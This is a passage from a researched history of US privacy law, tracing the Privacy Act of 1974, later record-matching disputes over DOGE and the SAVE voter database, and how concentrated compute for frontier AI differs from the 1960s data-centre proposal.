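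Ervin's four-year survey was prompted more by the Army's files on protesters than by the Center. It counted more than 1.25 billion records in 858 data banks. That is fewer than Long counted, but the files had not necessarily shrunk. Some agencies never replied, and Ervin complained that getting information from others was "like pulling teeth." His subcommittee concluded that Congress should require each data bank to have explicit statutory authority. Congress did not adopt this rule, which would have prevented the Center from opening without a new law, a possibility the Commerce Department's lawyer had raised in 1966.

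The next step came from inside the executive branch. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, appointed a committee in 1972 to study computerized personal records. Its report of July 1973, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed five rules that people now call fair information principles. Bushkin and Schaen (1975), in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, matched each one to a part of the Act:

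| Principle of 1973 | What the Privacy Act requires |
|---|---|
| No system of personal records may be secret | Agencies publish a notice describing each system |
| People can find out what is in their records and how others use them | Agencies let people see and copy their records, and list most outside disclosures |
| Information collected for one purpose stays there unless the person consents | Agencies get written consent for uses incompatible with the original purpose |
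| People can correct their records | Agencies answer requests for changes under set procedures |
| Record keepers make sure the data are reliable and prevent misuse | Agencies keep records accurate and secure |

These principles addressed Charles Reich's complaint about the student who could not see a damaging form, and Arthur Miller's about the job applicant who never learned why the government had turned him down. They did much less to address the concern of Vance Packard, who valued the effort it took to collect scattered records, because a complete profile still exists after a person has inspected and corrected it. Only the third principle limits how widely records can be shared, and the Act loosens that limit by letting agencies share records for any purpose "compatible" with the one they were collected for.

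### Watergate's share

The House held its first hearings on the legislation in June 1972, a few days after burglars broke into the Democratic National Committee's headquarters. The break-in was not yet a major scandal, so the House effort did not begin as a response to Watergate. But that year's bill never got past the subcommittee. By the autumn of 1974, the public had learned about White House enemies' lists and attempts to use tax records against political opponents, and Richard Nixon had resigned. The House passed its bill by 353 to 1, and in December the Senate approved a compromise by 77 to 8.

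A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union called Watergate "the symbolic catalyst" of the interest in privacy. The Senate Committee on Government Operations replied in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) that curious administrators and prying investigators had threatened privacy for many years before Watergate. Both were right, since Watergate did not supply the ideas in the bill but does explain the votes. Relyea adds that members wanted to honor Ervin, who had led the Senate's Watergate investigation and was about to retire. Federal agencies felt the same political pressure. According to a memorandum to President Ford (Cole 1974, in *S. 3418*), no agency had ever been enthusiastic about the legislation, but most had muted their objections because they expected him to sign it "for political reasons."

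The Center's share is smaller and harder to isolate. The House committee's history of its bill lists the Center with wiretaps, lie detectors, the loyalty investigations of the 1950s and the Army's files. Congress would still have had plenty of reasons to act if the economists had never proposed it. The proposal added the fear of agencies joining their files together, which wiretaps and lie detectors did not raise. It also gave several members of Congress years of practice in questioning officials about computers.

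### How the Privacy Act works

The Act applies to a *system of records*, meaning a group of records that a federal agency searches by a person's name, number or other identifier. Most of the Act does not apply to the same facts in a file that the agency searches only by county. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies may exempt their systems from most of the rules, and the House committee named the FBI's National Crime Information Center as an example.

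An agency has to publish a notice of each system in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, saying what the system contains and who receives its records. When it asks people for information, it must also tell them its legal authority, its main purpose, the expected uses and what happens if they refuse. ACUS's *Privacy Act Overview* (2025) adds that if the information could lead to someone losing a federal benefit, the agency should collect it from that person as far as practicable. According to Route Fifty's *Weakness in Privacy Act show every four years* (1996), a column by someone who had audited an agency's compliance, many of the notices were out of date, and some did not even hint that the government used desktop computers. Even accurate notices could alarm people. Holt quotes the historian Sarah Igo's judgment that a law meant to empower citizens ended up "stoking fears"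 of a surveillance society.

A person who finds a mistake can ask the agency to correct it, and the agency has ten working days to acknowledge the request. If the agency refuses, the person can ask a senior official to review the decision, which normally takes up to thirty working days. If the official also refuses, the person can add a statement of disagreement to the file or sue. The court decides the question without deferring to the agency.

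Under the Act's consent rule, an agency may not disclose a record to anyone outside the agency without the written request or consent of the person the record is about. The House committee thought this rule might be the most important part of its bill. The Act originally had eleven exceptions to the rule. Some are narrow, such as those for court orders and for emergencies that threaten someone's health or safety. The widest is for a *routine use*, a disclosure that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record.

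A dispute over farmers' tax returns shows how the rule and this exception work together. In January 1973, Nixon issued an order letting the Agriculture Department inspect the tax returns of about three million farmers so that it could compile mailing lists for statistical surveys. Farmers and members of Congress protested, the Internal Revenue Service delayed complying, and the administration withdrew the order in the spring of 1974. The House committee cited the plan as something its bill would prevent.

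Suppose one of the returns belongs to a farmer named Davis, who earned $9,000:

1. The Agriculture Department asks the IRS for Davis's name, address and income. Davis has not consented.
2. The IRS looks for an exception. The one for statistics does not help, because it covers only records that identify nobody, and the department wants names. No published routine use mentions farm surveys, so the IRS refuses.
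3. The state tax office asks for the same return, to check whether Davis reported the same income to the state. Davis has not consented to this either.
4. The IRS has published a notice listing state tax offices among its routine uses. Checking state taxes is compatible with collecting federal ones, so it sends the return.

The third and fourth steps follow an analysis that Ervin placed in the Congressional Record, which gave disclosures to state tax offices as an example of a routine use. Suppose the Agriculture Department comes back after the IRS has published a new notice listing farm surveys as a routine use. Under a House amendment summarized in the Congressional Record's *Privacy Act of 1974*, the public gets 30 days to comment, but nobody outside the IRS has to approve the notice. The only limit is that the use must be "compatible," and the IRS is the first to decide what that means.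 It might argue that better farm statistics lead to better farm taxes. The IRS could not do this today because Congress passed a stricter law for tax returns in 1976, but agencies still use such notices for most other records.

The remedies are weaker for a wrongful disclosure than for an inaccurate record. A court can order an agency to hand over or correct a file, but the Act does not provide for an order to stop a disclosure. Someone harmed by a disclosure can sue for damages but must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. Ervin's analysis described this standard as only somewhat harder to meet than gross negligence. An employee who knowingly makes a forbidden disclosure can be fined up to $5,000.

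The Act would have obstructed a separate Center but left room for much the same matching inside the Census Bureau, if other laws on the records allowed it. Its exception for statistics would not have let the IRS send named tax records to the independent office that Carl Kaysen's task force wanted. But another exception lets agencies send identifiable records to the Census Bureau for its censuses and surveys. The House committee trusted the bureau because the law governing it was strict and it made no decisions about individuals.

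### What Congress traded away

Ervin's own committee removed private companies from his bill. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted them covered, and noted that the five largest credit reporting companies had files on 54 million people. Business groups answered that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already applied to them, that Congress had not studied the rest of the private sector, and that customers would bear the cost. Richardson, whose department had produced the fair information principles, also thought the evidence too thin. Alan Westin, a consultant to the committee, thought it impractical and dangerous to try to regulate and register "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind."

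Business lobbying was only part of the reason the committee limited the bill mainly to federal agencies and told a new commission to study everyone else. Prominent supporters of privacy law also had doubts about covering everyone at once. In the Senate debate that November, Muskie (1974), one of the bill's sponsors, acknowledged "considerable pressures" to include state governments and private companies. He offered what he called a "very modest response," under which the commission would help states draft their own laws.

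The commission lost its powers in two stages. The board Ervin first proposed could have ordered an agency to stop breaking the law. His committee removed that power in August 1974, saying it lacked the evidence to justify such a strong regulator. The committee kept a permanent five-member commission that could demand documents and examine plans for new data banks. If the commission reported that a plan did not meet the Act's standards, the agency would have had to wait 60 days before going ahead, giving Congress time to step in.

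Ford objected even to this version. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (October 9, 1974), he opposed any separate body that could "second guess citizens and agencies," and said that individuals should enforce their own rights in court. The House bill had no commission. Ten members of the House committee protested, including Benjamin Rosenthal, who had sat on Gallagher's subcommittee in 1966. They wrote that it would be "more than naive" to expect agencies to enforce such a law aggressively against themselves.

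With Congress about to adjourn, the two committees let their staffs work out a compromise instead of calling a formal conference. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes the Act as passed "in great haste." The staffs reduced 108 differences to eight, and the committees' leaders settled the rest:

| Issue | Senate bill | House bill | Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
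| Supervision | Permanent commission to investigate and review plans | None | Commission to study the subject for two years |
| Sharing without consent | Tight limits | Any published routine use | Published routine uses compatible with the original purpose |
| What agencies may keep | Only what a purpose set by law requires | No general limit | Only what a purpose set by law or presidential order requires |
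| Damages | For negligence | For willful, arbitrary or capricious acts | For willful or intentional acts |

Relyea calls the reduction of the commission "the major concession." In return, the Senate kept its limit on what agencies could collect and got an easier standard for damages than the House had wanted. Ervin's analysis does not specify which concession was exchanged for which. The White House budget office told Ford that it would have preferred no commission but considered the study commission a big improvement on earlier versions.

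Congress assigned the Office of Management and Budget to oversee the Act and supervise the agencies that kept government files, but gave it no power to enforce the Act. The office had sponsored the Center when it was called the Bureau of the Budget. It was also part of the White House, and critics in 1966 had doubted that the White House could supervise the joining of such files.

Ford said in his signing statement that he wanted the federal government to fix its own practices before it prescribed remedies for the states and private business (White House, 1975). Congress soon had chances to go further. EDP Analyzer's *The Debate on Information Privacy* (1975) told computer managers about H.R. 1984, which would have extended privacy rules to state and local governments and all other organizations. The bill did not become law. The study commission reported in July 1977, but Congress did not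 enact its recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Although haste can explain what Congress left out in December 1974, it can't explain why those provisions were still missing years later.

### What the law says about a national data bank

The Senate committee's report came close to passing judgment on the Center. The committee wrote that dividing power among many agencies made government better run and more responsive to the public. It believed that "formal or de facto national data banks," created without certain legal guarantees, would tend to defeat those purposes. The words "de facto" covered linked computers, which Paul Baran had argued could be as dangerous as a single store. But the committee objected to data banks without guarantees, which fell short of a ban. It relied on advance notice and outside review to catch bad plans. The final Act kept a duty to notify Congress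 and the budget office of new systems but dropped the commission's review and the 60-day wait.

Agencies soon found that they could combine files without a central data bank. In 1977, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, by then under Joseph Califano, began comparing welfare rolls with lists of federal employees to find people drawing benefits they were not entitled to. The Civil Service Commission's lawyer objected that the government had not collected personnel records to detect welfare fraud, but the commission later released the records as a "routine use." Other agencies started similar programs, and in 1988 Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act to control them.

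The 1988 law applies when agencies use computers to compare records in order to check who qualifies for benefits or recover debts, and when they compare federal payroll records. The agencies must sign a written agreement stating the purpose, legal authority and expected savings, and a board of the agency's own senior officials must approve it. Before cutting off someone's benefits, the agency must verify what the computer found and give the person a chance to contest it. The law exempts matching for statistics or research that does not affect decisions about particular people, so the Center's ordinary work would not have needed these agreements.

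A clause near the end of the law addresses the old fear of a central data bank. It provides that nothing in the law authorizes an agency to set up "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' systems, or authorizes agencies to link their computerized systems directly.

The clause prevents an agency from citing the 1988 law as its permission for a national data bank, but Congress could still allow one in another statute. An agency might also claim that its existing powers are enough and publish a routine use for each transfer. Opponents would then have to show that those powers do not extend that far, or that the uses are incompatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. The clause would help them by removing one possible source of authority, but it sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. A law meant to stop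 the government from training an AI model on everyone's combined records would have to prohibit the training outright, because a clause like this one would still let the government seek authority elsewhere.

### Sweden and France

Sweden had already passed a stronger law in May 1973, after a public argument over the 1970 census. Any agency or company that wanted to keep a computerized register of people needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board, which could attach conditions and inspect the files. Registers that the government or parliament set up did not need permission, though the board gave its opinion on them. Holt notes that Richardson's committee in the United States looked at what Sweden, Canada and Britain were doing.

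The closest parallel to the Center was in France. Its national statistical institute was planning a system called SAFARI, which would have made it possible to link government files through each person's identification number. On March 21, 1974, *Le Monde* reported on it under the headline "Safari, or the hunt for the French." Within days, the prime minister barred ministries from linking files without his approval. The government then appointed a commission to study the problem, and parliament passed a law in January 1978.

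The French law created a permanent regulator, the National Commission on Informatics and Liberty. A ministry had to ask the commission's opinion before opening most files on people. If the opinion was unfavorable, the ministry could go ahead only with the agreement of France's highest administrative court. Most companies only had to declare their files to the commission and follow the rules.

So alarm about a government plan to link records could lead to a law that covered private organizations too. The Swedish and French approaches didn't depend on unusual knowledge, since the original version of Ervin's bill also included a regulator and private coverage. Westin's worry about numbers was still serious. The United States had about 26 times as many people as Sweden, and even Sweden stopped requiring a permit for every register in 1982, keeping the requirement for more sensitive ones. But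 the French system of declarations was much less burdensome, and Congress could have tried something like it after the study commission reported.

A regulator was politically harder to create in the United States than in Sweden or France, where a government that wanted such a law could usually count on parliament to pass it. The American commission would have overseen the president's own agencies, and the president could veto the bill creating it. The lopsided votes of 1974 do not show that Congress would have overridden a veto, because the bill that passed the House had no commission. But the Senate had voted for one, and a modest commission could plausibly have survived with more time or a president less opposed to it. A commission covering all private files was much less likely.

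A regulator would not necessarily have kept files apart, either. Sweden kept using personal numbers throughout its administration, and its researchers kept linking records. In 1986, Swedes were shocked to learn that sociologists had spent two decades compiling data on about 15,000 people born in 1953, most of whom did not know they were in the study. The researchers then had to remove the information that identified the subjects. A permanent American commission might have approved many of the matches that agencies carried out without one, but it would have had to examine them first.

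The American system has many *veto points*, stages at which an institution can stop a project by refusing to act or approve. That helped Gallagher in the 1960s, because the Budget Bureau knew it would eventually need Congress to pay for a full-scale Center. In 1974, the same feature helped the White House, which got the commission reduced to a study just by withholding its support. Veto points might help stop a dangerous concentration of AI, but they are likely to be just as useful to opponents of an AI regulator.

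## Whether privacy law has stopped later federal data pooling

The Privacy Act's first large test came in 1977, when Joseph Califano's department carried out Project Match, comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll despite a government lawyer's objection. A 1988 law regulated such comparisons but did not end them.

Congress did much better against Operation TIPS. In 2002, the Justice Department planned to recruit letter carriers, utility workers, truck drivers and others whose jobs took them past people's homes to report anything suspicious. It wanted to start with a million workers in ten cities. The Postal Service declined to take part. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, then added a provision to the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, prohibiting all work on the program by name. The network of workers never began operating, though federal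 agencies later asked the public for tips in other ways, including through the slogan "If You See Something, Say Something."

Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program, began the same year. Its managers wanted to search travel, purchase, telephone and medical records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. This went well beyond anything Richard Ruggles had proposed. In September 2003, Congress cut off the program's money and closed its office, but the spending law made an exception, described in a classified annex, for tools used in foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that two of the program's main projects had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names.

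The Privacy Act played little part in stopping either program. Congress banned one by name and withheld money for the other, and in both cases Republicans in Congress acted against a Republican administration.

### The order against "information silos"

On March 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agency heads to give his designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate them. He also demanded data from state programs that receive federal money. He called the barriers between files "information silos" and said removing them would expose waste and fraud. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it repealed no statute, but it told agencies to drop their own rules that blocked sharing.

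The case for the order begins with fraud, which the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 loses the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. If someone collects the same benefit in two states, only a comparison of the two states' files reveals the fraud. The administration also wanted to replace old technology and to use the combined records to enforce immigration and voting laws. Carl Kaysen's task force had also argued in 1966 that shared records would save money, but Kaysen wanted them for totals and averages, while fraud investigators and immigration officers need the names of individuals.

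The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that officials can use pooled records to build profiles, revoke benefits and choose people to investigate. It traces the Privacy Act to the "ill-fated proposal for a national databank" under Lyndon Johnson. That gives the National Data Center proposal too much credit for the Act, but EPIC's fear is the same one Cornelius Gallagher described. The 1988 law already let agencies match files to catch fraud, as long as they signed an agreement and checked each result before acting on it. The size of the fraud problem is a good reason to match records, but a weaker reason to skip those steps.

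### DOGE and the exception for employees

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, and Elon Musk led it. DOGE staff soon asked the Social Security Administration for records with the names still on them. The agency has Social Security numbers, bank account and tax information, and medical histories for nearly everyone in the country. Career officials resisted and then resigned, according to the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), and a new acting head gave DOGE the records.

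Two unions and a retirees' group, with seven million members between them, sued in February 2025. The dispute was mainly about one exception to the Privacy Act's consent rule. An agency doesn't need a person's consent to show their record to its own officers and employees who need it for their work. Some exception like this is necessary, because a clerk who decides disability claims has to read medical files. But the administration placed DOGE's people inside the agencies. Of the eleven at Social Security, five had temporary government appointments and six were on loan from other agencies. If they counted as Social Security employees, no record had left the agency, and the only remaining question was whether they needed the records for their work.

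Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, concluded that they probably did not, and barred most of the access in March and April 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the ban that June, about eleven weeks after her first order. The full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, lifted it altogether in April 2026.

Some of the most serious facts came out too late to affect that appeal. In a notice that the Fourth Circuit summarized, the government admitted that it had given Hollander inaccurate information and might not have fully obeyed her first order. DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorized outside server. Its staff may also have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states.

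In March 2026, a whistleblower claimed that a former DOGE member said he had taken Social Security data to a new job. The *Washington Post* reported the claim, but the government replied that the newspaper had not confirmed it, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026). One appeals judge warned his colleagues against giving weight to an untested accusation. Judge Hollander opened an inquiry into whether DOGE had defied her orders, and in June she refused to call it off, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

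The clearest ruling against DOGE came from New York, in a suit by federal employees' unions against the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on tens of millions of federal workers, retirees and job applicants. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote found that the office had violated the Privacy Act's limit on disclosure and its duty to keep records secure. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that she found nothing in the record to suggest a "modernization agenda" had prompted the office to open its systems so widely and so fast. Trujillo is a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped bring the case. In its request for judgment, EFF (2026) had asked Cote to forbid access based on a "need to be prepared" for future events, a standard that would let an agency show almost any file to almost any employee.

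Cote's ruling came 21 months after DOGE first got the records. The office had argued earlier that there was nothing left to decide, because only five DOGE agents still worked there and none could see the data. She had answered that the office could return to its old behavior once the case ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. By late October 2026 she had not chosen a remedy. The unions wanted any copies still held by DOGE agents to be destroyed, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), and the government argued that no further relief was necessary.

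Other judges have found it harder to decide whether DOGE's people were agency employees. Judge John Bates, in Washington, heard a similar case about the Labor Department, the health department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that he denied judgment to both sides in 2026 because they still disagreed about basic facts, including whether DOGE had arranged its people's jobs so that they were not really the agencies' employees.

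### What counts as harm, and what a court can do about it

To sue in federal court, a person needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the court could remedy. An agency's violation of the law isn't enough by itself. The government relied heavily on a 2021 Supreme Court decision about TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. TransUnion had compared its customers with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by first and last name only, so it flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. The Court let 1,853 people sue because the company had sent the false alerts to lenders, but it turned away 6,332 others whose alerts had stayed in the company's own files.

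Judge Steven Agee of the Fourth Circuit applied similar reasoning to DOGE in April 2025, in a case about records at the Education Department, the Treasury and the personnel office. As Fortune (2025) quotes him, "abstract access to personal information" was not a concrete injury. A year later, nine of the court's fifteen judges took the opposite view in the Social Security case. They compared DOGE's access to going through someone's wallet or opening their mail, which older law treats as a wrong even if the snooper tells nobody. They also compared DOGE, as the plaintiffs described it, to a "nosy janitor" whom a psychiatrist lets read a patient's private journal. The patient is plainly harmed, even though the janitor works in the same office.

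This is close to Vance Packard's 1966 complaint that a central file would do harm before anyone misused it. But the same court lifted the ban on DOGE's access, again by nine votes. Only three judges were in both majorities, and they decided little about the Privacy Act itself. The ban was a preliminary injunction, an order that a court issues before hearing the full case and only to prevent harm it can't repair later. The three judges thought the court could repair this harm by awarding damages or ordering DOGE to destroy the data. The other six relied mainly on the Supreme Court's earlier decision to suspend the ban.

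An earlier record-linkage case weakens the damages part of this reasoning in practice. In 2002, investigators compared a list of 45,000 pilots with Social Security's disability files to find people who had hidden an illness. They learned that Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot, had HIV. He sued under the Privacy Act for humiliation and distress, but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Act's "actual damages" cover only financial losses. Most of the seven million members would therefore receive no damages for DOGE's access unless it also cost them money. An order to destroy the data could help them more, but only if the court can find every copy, and the outside server makes that harder. The appeals court had to rule on the facts as of 2025, when the known disclosure was to eleven people inside the government.

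The Fourth Circuit did remove another obstacle for plaintiffs. An earlier panel had said judges should multiply the chances of winning each issue. A plaintiff with a 75 percent chance on each of five independent issues would have only a 24 percent chance overall (0.75^5), too low for an injunction. The full court rejected this method. Legal issues are seldom independent, since a judge who believes that DOGE's staff had no need for the records will probably also find that the agency acted carelessly in granting access. The panel's result still stood, and the case went back to the trial court without its injunction in May 2026, as Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reports.

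Federal employees may test the damages remedy directly in a proposed class action over DOGE's access to their records. A judge in Washington allowed the suit to proceed in March and has since declined to reconsider that decision, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

### A citizenship check for every voter

The fight over SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, produced the most important decision. Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check whether an immigrant qualified for benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), officials generally looked up one person at a time, by immigration number, and the system ordinarily had nothing on people born in the United States. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social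 Security's records and let states check whole voter lists at once. A check now works like this:

1. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number.
2. Homeland Security sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a matching record.
3. If it finds one, it returns the full nine-digit number and what its files show about citizenship. Homeland Security keeps the full number.
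4. SAVE tells the state either that the person is a citizen or that it needs more information. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the state is supposed to ask the voter for proof.

The third step fails for some naturalized citizens. One plaintiff, a Louisiana voter identified in court as J. Doe 4, got a Social Security number before becoming a citizen. Social Security doesn't require people to report the change, so its file still lists the voter as a foreigner. The agency had warned that its citizenship data were good enough for its own purposes but "may not be current" for other uses. The critics of 1966 had predicted this kind of error when they said that facts would mislead once taken out of the office that understood them.

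By April 2026, states had run more than 60 million voters through SAVE, which flagged about 21,000 as possible noncitizens, or about one in 2,900 (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*). Some of them were certainly citizens. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Anthony Nel, a citizen born in South Africa, lost his Texas registration because he didn't answer a letter in time, and got it back after showing officials his passport. The burden of a wrong record falls on the citizen, who may not learn of it until the registration is gone, even if, as the administration can reply, a flag only starts an inquiry and most voters pass without noticing.

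The agencies published the Privacy Act notices for the new system only after the League of Women Voters, EPIC and several citizens sued in September 2025. Tens of thousands of people sent in objections, but the agencies changed nothing, which the routine-use procedure allows.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block SAVE in November 2025 because she saw no proof of irreparable harm. But on June 22, 2026, after full arguments, she threw out the expanded system and both notices. She found that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act and that Homeland Security had no authority to build it. She wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens" (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). The department's top lawyer replied that the left was fighting to stop the administration "from solving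 problems they insist do not exist." On September 4, the appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to leave her ruling in force, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

Three weeks later, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling by a 6–3 vote, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Court accepted that J. Doe 4 probably had standing, but it based this on the trouble of proving citizenship rather than on officials having seen the voter's records, so it left open whether the intrusion itself is enough of an injury.

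The majority thought the challengers would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law. "Notwithstanding any other provision" of federal law, it bars officials from restricting one another from sending citizenship information to the immigration authorities. It also requires those authorities to answer states' questions about a person's status. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the law restrains only officials, whereas here the Privacy Act itself imposed the limit. The majority called this distinction illusory because someone has to invoke the Act to refuse. If the majority is right, the 1996 law overrides the Privacy Act's consent rule for citizenship data about everyone in the country, even though the relevant clause doesn't mention voter lists.

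The Court was predicting the outcome of the appeal, which the D.C. Circuit had expedited. The government can use SAVE in the meantime. Sooknanan's ban was in effect for about three of the system's first sixteen months.

### Records that the states control

The Justice Department began asking states in 2025 for their complete voter rolls, including driver's license numbers and parts of Social Security numbers. The department said it needed the rolls to check that states were removing ineligible voters, as federal law requires. Some states complied, but many refused or offered only the public version. The department sued more than twenty of them. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed its suit against California, partly on privacy grounds, and the department appealed.

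Here the government had to go to court to get the data, whereas at Social Security the plaintiffs had to sue to take it back. The Agriculture Department met similar resistance in May 2025, when it demanded that states hand over records on millions of people who receive food stamps. EPIC and its allies sued, and the department backed down temporarily, though EPIC says the threat remains.

On March 31, 2026, Trump ordered Homeland Security to use SAVE and other federal data to compile a list of eligible citizen voters in each state, and told the Postal Service to restrict mail ballots. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and a judge in Massachusetts barred the government from enforcing the order through the midterm elections. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court lifted that ban on August 24. The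 majority ruled that the states had no right to challenge the order and did not decide whether it was legal, according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

The states' defeat did not settle the matter because another judge had already issued a nationwide injunction on constitutional grounds (National Constitution Center, 2026). On September 3, a federal judge again blocked the administration from carrying out the order for the midterms (Rivas, 2026, *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*). The constitutional claims about who runs elections delayed this list more than the Privacy Act did.

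### Then and now

In 1966, the Budget Bureau asked for advice, published it and answered questions before it copied any tapes for the Center. The later stages needed money from Congress, so Gallagher could get concessions by continuing to object. In 2025, the files were already on computers that the president's appointees controlled, and DOGE needed little more than login access. Opponents learned much of what happened from resignations, leaks and court filings, usually after someone had seen the data. In August 2025, for example, days before he left the agency, Social Security's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE had put a copy of the main file of Social Security numbers on a cloud server without independent security checks.

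Congress had much less to do with the outcome this time. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and other Democrats introduced a bill in March 2025 to strengthen the Privacy Act, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked experts how to update the act. But judges decided the DOGE and SAVE cases mainly under laws passed between 1946 and 1996. Party loyalty probably explains much of the difference. Gallagher, Edward Long and Sam Ervin were Democrats who challenged a Democratic administration, and Armey was a Republican who challenged a Republican one. In 2025, Trump's fellow Republicans controlled both houses, and the main proposals for new limits came from Democrats.

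| Program | What opponents used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Match, 1977 | A lawyer's objection under the Privacy Act | Went ahead; Congress regulated matching in 1988 |
| Operation TIPS, 2002 | A law banning it by name | Never opened |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Congress's control of money | Office closed; some projects reportedly moved |
| DOGE at Social Security | Privacy Act suit | Ban suspended in June 2025 and lifted in April 2026; inquiry into DOGE's compliance opened |
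| DOGE at Education, Treasury and the personnel office | Privacy Act suit | Injunction lifted; case back in the trial court |
| DOGE at the personnel office (New York case) | Privacy Act suit | Ruled unlawful in October 2026; remedy undecided later that month |
| DOGE at Labor, health and consumer finance | Privacy Act suit | No final ruling; facts in dispute |
| Expanded SAVE | Privacy Act and Social Security Act suit | Struck down in June 2026; ruling suspended in September during the appeal |
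| State voter rolls | States' refusals | Justice Department lost against California and appealed |
| Voter lists ordered on March 31, 2026 | Suits by states and voters' groups | Blocked for the midterms in early September 2026 |

The table probably understates what the Privacy Act achieves, because it includes only programs that somebody tried to carry out. Officials may have dropped other plans after their lawyers said the Act forbade them, and dropped plans rarely make the news. The Act also gave Social Security's career staff a reason to refuse DOGE, and it let the unions bring the lawsuit that led to the government's admissions. Several of the cases are unfinished, and the Supreme Court could still rule against SAVE.

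But when an administration is determined to combine records it already has, the Act has so far delayed it by weeks or months. Officials can treat newcomers as employees, publish a new routine use or find another law that overrides the Act, and the people in the files have to prove in court that the officials were wrong. The limits that lasted longer required the executive to get something from someone else first, such as money from Congress or voter rolls from a state. The commission Ervin originally proposed would have added such a check inside the federal government by reviewing new data systems before they opened. Congress dropped the commission in 1974 to get the bill signed.

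## How frontier AI differs from a planned government data center

A company can train a larger AI model by raising money from investors and customers and renting or buying chips, without asking Congress for money or a state for its voter rolls. Opponents of a private AI project therefore have to get somebody to act, while opponents of the Center only had to keep the Budget Bureau from proceeding. They also face several companies instead of one small office, and those companies control some AI inputs much more tightly than other inputs.

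### Compute and chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners. These figures leave out smuggled chips and count a chip as American if an American company owns it, wherever it is.

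The companies that build frontier AI often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
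| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centers |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation worldwide at roughly 16 million, assuming chips go into service three months after they are sold. On that assumption, the five developers' share was about 38 percent. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. Much of the remaining compute probably runs smaller developers' models and the systems that choose ads and social media posts.

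The leaders' share of compute could grow quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Suppose two companies together start with 20 percent of the total, and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, so it reaches about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, because spending on chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising at that rate. But Anthropic's compute spending, at least, has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

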